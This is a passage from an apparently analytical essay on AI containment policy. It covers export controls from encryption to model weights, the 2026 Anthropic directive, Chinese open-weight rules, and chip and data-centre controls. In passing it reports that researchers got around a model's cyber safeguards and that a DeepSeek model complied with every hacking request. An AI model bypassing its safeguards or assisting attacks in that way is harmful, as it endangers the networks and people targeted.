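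The controls had more effect on commercial products. From 1992, companies could easily get permission to export programs with keys of up to 40 bits. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys, and each extra bit doubles the number. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 workstations to find the key to a message from the weaker version in eight days. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found another 40-bit key in three and a half hours with 250 computers. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The machine tried 90 billion keys per second and could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

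The 40-bit limit probably delayed strong encryption in everyday products outside North America by about five years. The delay may have been valuable to the NSA, but how much intelligence it gained is not public. The limit did not stop people who looked for stronger encryption. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of them strong. American companies lost sales and had to duplicate work because of the controls, and their foreign customers got weak security. Some of the damage outlasted the law. In 2015 researchers discovered FREAK, an attack that tricked browsers and websites into using old export-grade keys, which roughly a third of encrypted websites still accepted.

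The encryption controls mostly affected people who used whatever encryption came with their browser, who were not the people the NSA was most worried about. With AI, casual misuse is a larger part of the concern, so a control that stops only casual users might achieve more. Substitutes for a restricted AI model are also harder to make, since volunteers could write PGP in their spare time but could not train a leading model that way. But people don't have to build a substitute if another developer has published one.

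### Source code as speech

The encryption rules treated the same text differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 the State Department let Phil Karn, an engineer, export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which included the source code of several ciphers. The department refused to let him export a floppy disk with the same code.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle and discuss it with other researchers. Officials said this required a licence, and Bernstein sued in 1995. In May 1999 a federal appeals court panel ruled two to one against the government. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, so the First Amendment, which protects free speech, applies to it. The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, meaning that people needed official permission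 before they could speak. American courts rarely accept prior restraints, and this one gave officials nearly unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a decision and left applicants no way to challenge a refusal in court.

In September the court agreed to rehear the case before more judges, which cancelled the first decision. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government gave up most of the controls. Companies could now export retail products with keys of any length to most customers after a single government review, and programmers could post source code online if they notified the government. Both the lawsuit and the software industry had put pressure on the government, and by then the controls protected little.

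### Export licences and published material

Cremean (2026) describes export controls as federal rules that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them for most civilian technology with military uses. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. If a licence is needed, BIS consults other departments and then grants it, grants it with conditions or refuses it. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country.

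Published material is generally exempt. BIS considers software published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Without this exemption, a professor would need a licence to give a lecture or post a paper, and the government would have to defend many more cases like Bernstein's. A licence also achieves little once anyone in the world can download the item. (The encryption rules were an exception, because for several years they required a licence even for encryption software that was already public.)

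Under the exemption, a developer may need a licence to sell an AI model's weights to one company in Switzerland but not to give them to everyone in the world. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, followed the same pattern. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says the rule required a licence to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. The control on weights applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the strongest open-weight model. As open-weight models improved, the control would have covered fewer closed models. BIS knew that publishing weights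 carried risks but judged that the economic and social benefits outweighed them for the time being.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that the rule also gave countries that wanted to avoid Washington's control a reason to choose open-weight models. The rule would have covered foreign developers who trained advanced models on American-controlled chips, unless they published the weights. This exemption would have encouraged developers to publish weights, even as the rule made the most advanced closed weights harder to export.

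Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, so the control on weights was never tested in practice. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce said the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reports that BIS sent a follow-up rule to the White House for review in February 2026. BIS had said it planned to rescind parts of the framework and introduce a more streamlined one.

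### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary system in which the government could examine top AI models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

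The directive applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, Fortune reported. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not establish every user's nationality at once, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, which calls the directive the first known American use of export controls to regulate an AI model.

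The government was worried about the method Amazon's researchers had used to get around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic called the directive to suspend access to the model the result of a "misunderstanding", in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (*Defensemirror.com*, 2026). The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a statute to set out the process. It also said officials had not given it a detailed written explanation.

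After a partial restoration, Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's notice that it would begin restoring access the next day. By then the government had also turned its attention to OpenAI, which limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After that, neither company needed a formal licence for its models, but both had learned that the government might intervene before or after a launch. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, concluded that this amounted to licensing in practice. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework.

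Within hours, the directive ended all use of both models outside Anthropic, which no government could do with published weights. But it was poorly targeted, since American hospitals and banks lost access along with foreign spies. When MIT distributed PGP, it relied on users' own declarations. Anthropic could also have asked customers to declare their nationality, but a false answer would have put the company at risk of breaking the law. The identity checks in Anthropic's restricted cyber programme might allow a narrower response next time, but only for the relatively few customers who go through them.

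### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Someone in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the model's weights or source code. Export rules have traditionally covered sending an item abroad or releasing technology to a foreigner. In 2009 BIS advised that a company selling computing capacity over the internet does not export anything merely by providing the service. On this reading, a hosted model is not exported when foreigners use it.

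The government could argue that Fable 5's answers sometimes contain controlled technology, which might include a working exploit for a power station's control system. This would justify requiring a licence for such answers, but the directive also stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 for unrelated tasks, such as improving a cover letter.

Just Security suggests a different legal basis, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often done this, through "is informed" letters, for chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. This power might not require an export in the usual sense, which would help the government. But the concern the government raised with Anthropic was about finding software vulnerabilities, which has no obvious connection to weapons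 of mass destruction.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says there is no precedent for requiring a licence on these grounds for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory powers. Mayer Brown warns that if BIS can regulate remote access under existing law, the precedent could affect many more developers. The case became much less urgent when the government lifted the controls less than three weeks after imposing them.

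In January 2026 the House of Representatives had already passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled items. This suggests that many members thought existing law did not clearly cover remote use. According to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS 2026), BIS released an interim final rule on remote access on 16 November. The rule cannot settle whether the June directive was lawful when Commerce issued it, and a company that objects to the rule can still argue that Congress never gave BIS the power to control remote access.

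### Whether the directive withheld anything

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* raises the question of whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. Just Security also notes Anthropic's position that the weaknesses at issue were minor and common to other models. Anthropic's tests support that position for the one exploit in Amazon's report, but they do not show that other models could match Fable 5 on harder tasks.

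The critics argue more broadly that rivals were ready to take over. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, point out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the directive and advertised it as borderless. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model the following day, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted its own model as free from export-control risk. By AISI's measure, though, GLM-5.2 was months behind on cyber tasks. It may have been a good substitute for customers who only needed help with ordinary programming, but it would not have been one for a state hacking group that wanted Fable 5's best abilities.

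Graylin and Rosenwasser also think the directive taught foreign customers that depending on American AI is risky. They note that Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models, rose from under 2 percent in late 2024 to about 61 percent among top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have had other causes, such as price, since it began long before June. Their point about trust is still plausible, because a foreign bank that lost access overnight has a good reason to keep a model on its own computers, even one it never uses.

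They are less convincing about Anthropic's staff. They say a ban on foreign nationals shuts most engineers at American labs out of their own models, because up to 70 percent of technical staff there are foreign-born. But many foreign-born engineers have become citizens, and American export rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens. The share of engineers shut out was probably much smaller, though even a small share could seriously disrupt work on a model.

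### Proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models

A month after the directive, the debate shifted from whether foreigners could use American models to whether Americans could download Chinese ones. Fedasiuk's *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026) describes the release of Kimi K3 in July as packing a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle. According to Tech Policy Press, some administration officials suggested retaliating for the distillation of American models with export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. One reported idea was to forbid American companies to use them.

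CNAS argued for restrictions in August. It said that Chinese models have consistently weak safeguards, citing a DeepSeek model that complied with every request from government testers for help with hacking and online scams. It also accused Chinese developers of relying on smuggled chips and distilled American models, and said that their products were displacing those of American open-weight developers. The safeguards argument is the weakest, because anyone can remove the refusals from an American open-weight model too. The displacement argument is stronger as industrial policy but has little to do with preventing misuse.

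On 24 July NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft, Dell, IBM, Hugging Face and more than 20 other companies published a joint letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). CEPA reports that OpenAI signed a few days later. The companies opposed a ban on open weights, pointing out that open-source software, which developers can freely study and modify, came to support most of the internet and many military systems. They also asked policymakers not to treat all distillation as theft, since every major lab uses the technique, and called for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to address unlawful copying. Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open weights, including NVIDIA, which sells chips to people who run them.

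Anthropic (2026) published a response from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom some people had accused of wanting a ban to protect the company's business. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated one and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He gave two main reasons for opposing a ban on their use by American businesses:

1. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will use a very powerful model for military superiority or repression. It could train such a model in secret and never publish it.
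2. He also fears that criminals will use models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but these people are unlikely to work for legitimate American businesses.

Instead, Amodei wants to keep powerful chips out of China, act against large-scale distillation and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He disagrees with the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he worries that an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He thinks a particular open-weight model should be tested to find out whether it is too dangerous, and he accepts that this would work only if China took part.

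Amodei's second reason for opposing a ban is convincing for files that people download themselves. A ban that also covered hosting might be somewhat more effective, because Hugging Face, the main place to find such models, is an American company, and casual users would have to look elsewhere. But a ban would also have stopped Hugging Face's security team from using GLM 5.2 to investigate the July break-in, while any attacker who had already downloaded a copy could have kept using it.

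An American export control cannot restrict weights that a Chinese company publishes from China. Another commentary in Just Security argues that export controls on American open-weight models would force developers to check who their users were, which would defeat the purpose of open access, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that domestic rules penalising open weights would favour closed American systems and leave leadership in open ones to other countries.

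Governments could also regulate open-weight models without banning them. Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but says it doesn't follow that open-weight developers should be exempt from duties to reduce risk. Such duties could require an American developer to run tests like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss before publication. They would have less force against the Chinese developer Moonshot, which published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

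### China's own controls

Chinese law already requires developers to pass a security assessment and register public-facing services with the country's internet regulator before launch. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 large models had gone through this process by the end of 2025. These rules cover what companies offer inside China, but in 2026 the government also began to consider what should be allowed to leave the country.

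In July, Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models and toughening penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that the options went as far as barring public release. About a week later, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, and also called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. CNAS expects these two aims to become harder to reconcile as Chinese models improve, because publishing the weights puts them beyond Beijing's control too.

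Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that continuing to publish weights helps China make up for a shortage of computing power, gives Chinese chipmakers models to design for and exploits the lack of American legal tools against published weights. They expect a three-tier system in which developers would release basic models freely, put the most advanced through a security review and keep the most sensitive inside China. Graham Webster writes in Tech Policy Press that the government can certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, through the law or otherwise. The release of Kimi K3 therefore suggests that officials did not consider it a serious problem.

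On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control list. They would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the prohibited items include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence. The commerce ministry also wants to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own.

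AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft excludes use through websites, apps and connections from other programs. Chinese companies could therefore keep selling hosted access abroad while the government gained more control over transfers of the technology. In June, the American government had done nearly the reverse, restricting hosted use but not published weights. The table compares how the four sets of rules treat the same acts.

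| Rules | Sending a copy to a foreign customer | Publishing for everyone | Letting foreigners use a hosted system |
|---|---|---|---|
| US encryption controls, mid-1990s | Licence for strong encryption | Books exempt; licence for posting code online | Not at issue |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Licence for the most advanced closed weights | Exempt | Outside the control on weights |
| Directive to Anthropic, June 2026 | Licence for two models | Not at issue | Licence for the same two models |
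| China's draft, October 2026 | Ban or licence for listed technologies | Exempt if already public; simpler licences for open-source exports | Excluded |

China's exemption for published material seems narrower than the American one. It covers technology that is already public, but the simplified licence for open-source exports suggests that a developer may need permission before publishing something new that contains a listed technology. If the final rules work this way, Beijing could block a release before publication, after which it would be too late to stop it. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS interprets the draft rules as a potential shift away from China's long support for open-weight models.

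The ministries accepted comments until 15 November, and exporters had to begin registering certain transfers on the day the draft came out. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro during the comment period, so the draft did not immediately stop releases. This is weak evidence about the effect of the final rules, because Moonshot had already removed hacking material from the model's training, and a developer that expects tighter rules has a reason to publish early.

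### Whether publishing weights is free speech

An American law requiring a licence to publish model weights would raise the question in Bernstein's case again. The court withdrew its 1999 decision, so it is not binding, but its reasoning is still useful. The judges relied on source code being a language in which people communicate ideas, and they said they were not deciding about all software.

Weights are harder to fit into that reasoning. Nobody writes them by hand, and a person who looks at billions of numbers learns almost nothing. Most people download them to run a model, much as they would buy a machine. But researchers also publish weights to share their results, and other researchers study them with software. A music recording also means nothing to a person without a player, and it is clearly protected speech. The comparison is imperfect because a recording reproduces what a musician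 chose to express, while a model produces answers that its developer never saw.

Even if weights are speech, the government can sometimes regulate what they do. Film studios sued a magazine that had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs, and in 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order to take it down. The court agreed that the program was speech but found that the law behind the order targeted its ability to unlock films, not the ideas in it. Such a law has to serve an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary. A rule against publishing models that were found in testing to help with biological weapons would probably meet that standard more easily than a rule against open weights in general.

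A ban on Chinese weights would also affect Americans who want to receive them. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. But in January 2025 it upheld a law that required the video app TikTok to separate from its Chinese owner or close in the United States. The court's main reason was the data the app collected about Americans. That reason also applies to a chatbot hosted in China, but it is much weaker for a model that an American company runs on its own computers, because the company need not send any data back to the developer.

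The procedure for restricting software could matter as much as the purpose. The judges in Bernstein's case objected that officials could delay indefinitely and that no court could review a refusal. The June directive came in a private letter and, according to Anthropic, lacked a detailed written explanation. A licensing law with published criteria, a short deadline and a quick appeal to a court would be easier to defend, although officials may need more than a few weeks to find out what a new model can do.

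## Whether chips supply the missing bottleneck

A file crosses borders easily, but a program also needs a machine to run on, and only a few companies can make the chips for the largest AI models. Khawam thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, and chips are the obvious candidate. Suleyman is pessimistic about software, but in a 2023 interview for Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, he argued that humans can keep control of AI because "these technologies are grounded in chips". Chips give software a physical bottleneck if governments can guard them well enough, which depends on what the chips are needed for.

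### Training a model, running one copy and running many

Training a leading model takes a great many chips, joined by fast connections and working on the same job for weeks or months. The newest leading models probably took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule.

The table shows roughly how long three collections of chips would need for 10²⁶ operations if they ran at 40 percent of their top speed for 8-bit arithmetic. More precise arithmetic would take longer. The sizes of the collections are given in H100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Those of the two data centres come from *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

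| Chips | Equivalent in H100s | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 64 H100s | 64 | 63 years |
| Huawei's data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 81,000 | 18 days |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2, Tennessee | About 1.1 million | 31 hours |

For training, advanced chips resemble enriched uranium in that a small quantity achieves almost nothing and the supply comes from a few plants. The resemblance ends once the model is trained, because the weights no longer depend on the chips that produced them.

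Running one copy takes far less. gpt-oss-120b is 60 gigabytes, so it fits in the 80 gigabytes of memory on a single H100. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each, its weights would fill about 18 H100s, before counting the memory needed for users' conversations. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators. Estimates in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* imply about $57,000 of capital spending and 1.5 kilowatts of power per chip at Horinger. At those ratios, 64 chips would cost about $3.6 million and draw about 100 kilowatts, which is less than many large supermarkets use. A hobbyist couldn't afford that, but a well-funded criminal group could, and the installation would be too small to identify by satellite.

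The number of copies of a model that someone can run depends on the supply of chips. A state that wanted to attack thousands of networks at once might need tens of thousands of chips. But there is no minimum quantity, unlike for a bomb or a large training run, and the copies don't have to be in the same place. A thousand sets of 64 chips in a thousand buildings can do about as much work as 64,000 chips in one building. A shortage of chips therefore limits how much someone can do with a model but doesn't prevent them from using it.

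### Few makers and visible sites

TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most leading AI chips and depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory stacked close to the processor, and three companies in South Korea and the United States make nearly all of it. A government with influence over these companies can restrict a rival's supply of chips, but it would have to reach everyone with a copy of a published program to restrict it in the same way.

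Memory is currently the tightest constraint on Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories produce more. It also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte by then, so Huawei would produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home, that would rise to only about 11 percent. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) conclude that Huawei will improve substantially by 2030 but is unlikely to catch up, because export controls restrict its most important ways of expanding.

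Large data centres are also hard to hide. Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's capacity from commercial satellite images. They measured the cooling equipment on and around the buildings to work out how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were there. They left out some nearly identical-looking buildings because these had few cooling towers. Coloured ghosts around the cooling fans in some images showed that the fans were turning, so the buildings were probably in use.

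Horinger, one of the largest AI data centres in China, is estimated to have about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest in the world. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, which is much less precise than the IAEA's accounts of uranium in kilograms. The images also don't show what the chips compute, but they do give early warning. Builders began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, about 20 months before the first building was operating in June 2025.

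The 7 percent figure compares two sites, not two countries, and it doesn't mean Chinese companies cannot train advanced models. Horinger could finish 10²⁶ operations in under three weeks. The shortage more likely limits how many large training runs and experiments Chinese developers can carry out, and how many customers they can serve. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the closed models in general ability. This is weak evidence that chip controls fail, because Chinese developers have also distilled American models and may have used smuggled or rented chips. Nobody knows how long the lag would be if China could buy as many chips as it wanted.

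### Cheaper training and cheaper use

A control on chips is less durable because the computing power needed for a given level of ability has been falling. In 2019 two students at Brown University spent about $50,000 on computing to build a copy of the largest GPT-2. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy trained a model of the same size for about $672. The cost fell about 74-fold in five years, or about 2.4-fold a year. GPT-2 is small and old, so the largest models may not follow the same path, but better training methods have lowered costs for larger models too. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012.

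If that rate continued, training a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take one sixty-fourth as many in four years. Training it on 64 H100s would then take about one year instead of 63. Chip controls can therefore delay the spread of a particular ability, but probably cannot keep it scarce for decades.

Better methods also benefit developers with more chips, so they can stay ahead even as older abilities take fewer chips to reproduce. This lead is useful against an opponent who needs a better model than the defenders have, as in a contest between two countries' cyber agencies. It helps much less if a fixed level of ability is enough to do the damage, as might be the case when someone uses a model to help build a biological weapon.

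Using a model has also become cheaper. In July 2026 AISI compared the costs of two open-weight models with those of the closed models closest to them in performance on short cyber tasks. A run on one of its simulated networks used up to 100 million tokens. The table shows the cost of such a run and the average cost per task, counting only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Model | 100-million-token run | Task that both models always solved |
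|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (closed) | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $46 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 (closed) | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 | $0.28 |

For $10,000, an attacker could buy about 118 runs at $85 or 8,400 at $1.19, but the cheap runs achieved less. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the main simulated network than Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from seven months earlier that was not among the best of its time. The last column is a fairer comparison because both models finished the work, and V4-Pro was still about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5, but the tasks in that column are probably the easier ones. AISI also used the developers' advertised prices, which may not match what the computing cost.

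The low price of a run is compatible with the 64 accelerators for Kimi K3 because a cloud company spreads the cost of its chips over many customers, whereas somebody who wants a private copy needs the whole machine. Kimi K3 is expensive even to rent, by the standards of open-weight models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* noted before the weights came out that Kimi K3 might get closer to the best closed models than other open-weight models do, but at a much higher cost.

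If few people have enough chips to run a model themselves, most will use it through a company that could check who they are, keep records and refuse harmful requests. This partly restores the control that hosted access provides. But the developer has no say in what these companies do, and any company with enough chips can offer the model, so customers rejected by other providers need to find only one careless provider.

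Hardware requirements may also delay a small hospital longer than they delay a hostile state, a difference that Commey's model allows for. They keep casual attackers from having a private copy of Kimi K3, but many of them would be content with a smaller model that fits on one chip.

### What export licences can enforce

Export licensing lets a government decide who may buy advanced chips in bulk. It works best against companies that want tens of thousands of new chips from a known seller. A buyer who needs 64 can more easily use a front company or the second-hand market. Chips also become outdated within several years, so a country that cannot buy new ones gradually falls behind even if it keeps its old ones.

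In late 2026, the American government still allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has about the same top speed as an H100, so three million of them would equal about 37 sites like Horinger. The effect of the controls therefore depends heavily on how many licences the government grants.

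Congress was considering a stricter law, the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills for the annual defence act (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the bills needed to join the package. Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century, so the bills had a good chance of becoming law, but they had not yet been enacted.

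The Commerce Department had already tightened the rules on shipments through other countries. An interim final rule in force since 19 November requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies based in America or with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The rule also removed the unenforced control on model weights, leaving American export policy more clearly focused on hardware.

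### Customer checks at data centres

A company that cannot buy chips can rent them in another country over the internet. According to BIS (2026), the November rule is mainly meant to stop companies from getting around chip controls this way. Exporters of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre abroad will use the chips to supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba would therefore count as Chinese. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate who owns or controls their customers. It exempts the recommendation systems of shops and social media companies.

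The rule's threshold limits it to large-scale computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. On the same assumptions as before, these chips would take more than five years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But they could run nearly 12 copies of Kimi K3 at 64 chips each, and a Chinese company could rent that many chips without triggering the requirement.

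A customer might try to stay below the threshold by renting from several data centres. The rule counts linked data centres together if they share resources and work as a unit. This works for training, which needs the chips to exchange data constantly. But copies of a finished model can run separately, so someone who only wants to run many copies could spread them across unconnected providers, each of which would see only modest use.

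The checks also depend on honest answers about ownership, which shell companies can hide, but the checks would still give officials information they currently lack. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government needs some kind of "Know Your Customer" scheme even to enforce its existing chip controls. A provider that knows its customers could also notice when one customer's use suddenly looks like a large training run, although whether a licence is needed under the rule depends on where the customer is headquartered and the amount of computing power, not on what the customer computes.

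Data centres that already supplied such customers have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Officials will decide on applications case by case. The rule is in force, but the government is accepting comments until 19 January and could still change it. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable, so companies may challenge them.

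### Controls built into chips

Location verification checks whether a chip is still at the destination recorded in its licence. The Chip Security Act, another bill being considered for inclusion in the defence act, would require this for advanced chips sold abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements by the company, and signals from the chip (pings) as possible methods.

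One way to verify a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a server. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip takes four milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 600 km away and cannot be in China. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot make it arrive sooner. The chip also has to sign the answer with a secret key, so that another machine cannot reply in its place.

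An owner who extracted the key could move the chip and leave another device in Singapore to answer the pings. The TEE.fail attack on server processors showed that someone with physical access to a machine can sometimes extract its keys. But if each chip had its own key, a smuggler would have to repeat the attack on every chip. Pings could therefore make it much harder to smuggle thousands of chips, even if they fail to stop a skilled person from smuggling a few. Pings would not detect a Chinese company using chips in Malaysia remotely, because those chips are where they should be.

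Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, have given different impressions of whether this is practical. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that they could do it. The association had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm Foster's account, so it has still made no public commitment.

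The bill may also produce weaker checks than its supporters expect. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms. One is "periodic" inspection, which could be announced in advance, so a smuggler might have time to prepare. The department would have up to a year after the law passed to impose the requirement. Rehman has no legal training, but both points follow from the bill's wording.

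Chips could also enforce limits on use. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND described two such designs in 2024. In one, a chip performs only the amount of computing its licence allows, then needs a new licence. In the other, a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips, so it can run models but is not useful for large-scale training. But foreign buyers may refuse chips that another government can restrict. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, although Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoor.

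### Models and chips already in circulation

None of these measures can recall published weights. If Nvidia stopped selling chips to China, everyone who had downloaded Kimi K3 would still have it, and Chinese companies would still have their existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. If these chips suit the model and each copy uses 64 of them, that is enough to run about 14,000 copies. Chip controls could still delay or weaken the next model, which would give defenders more time to prepare. They are therefore most useful before a dangerous model exists, when nobody can be sure how dangerous it will be.

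## What different writers propose

Most people who write about containment propose several measures at once, because controls on chips can slow the development of new models but cannot recall models already released. Four questions help to compare their programmes: what the programme controls, who decides, what must be true for it to work, and what happens when a copy escapes.

### Ten steps toward containment

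Suleyman and Bhaskar begin *The Coming Wave* with a chapter called "Containment Is Not Possible" and end it with "Ten Steps Toward Containment". The steps are:

1. Fund research on AI safety and biosafety on the scale of the Apollo programme.
2. Audit AI models to verify that safety measures work.
3. Use bottlenecks in hardware, for example through export controls, to buy time.
4. Get critics to help build AI themselves.
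5. Give AI companies aims besides profit.
6. Have governments build technology of their own and learn enough to regulate it.
7. Agree on treaties against the spread of the most dangerous abilities.
8. Create a culture in which developers admit failures openly.
9. Build a public movement that can demand controls.
10. Make the measures reinforce each other, so that society reaches a fairly stable state and does not depend on delay.

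Only steps 3 and 7 directly limit who can get a technology. Most of the others would change how companies build it and how well governments understand it.

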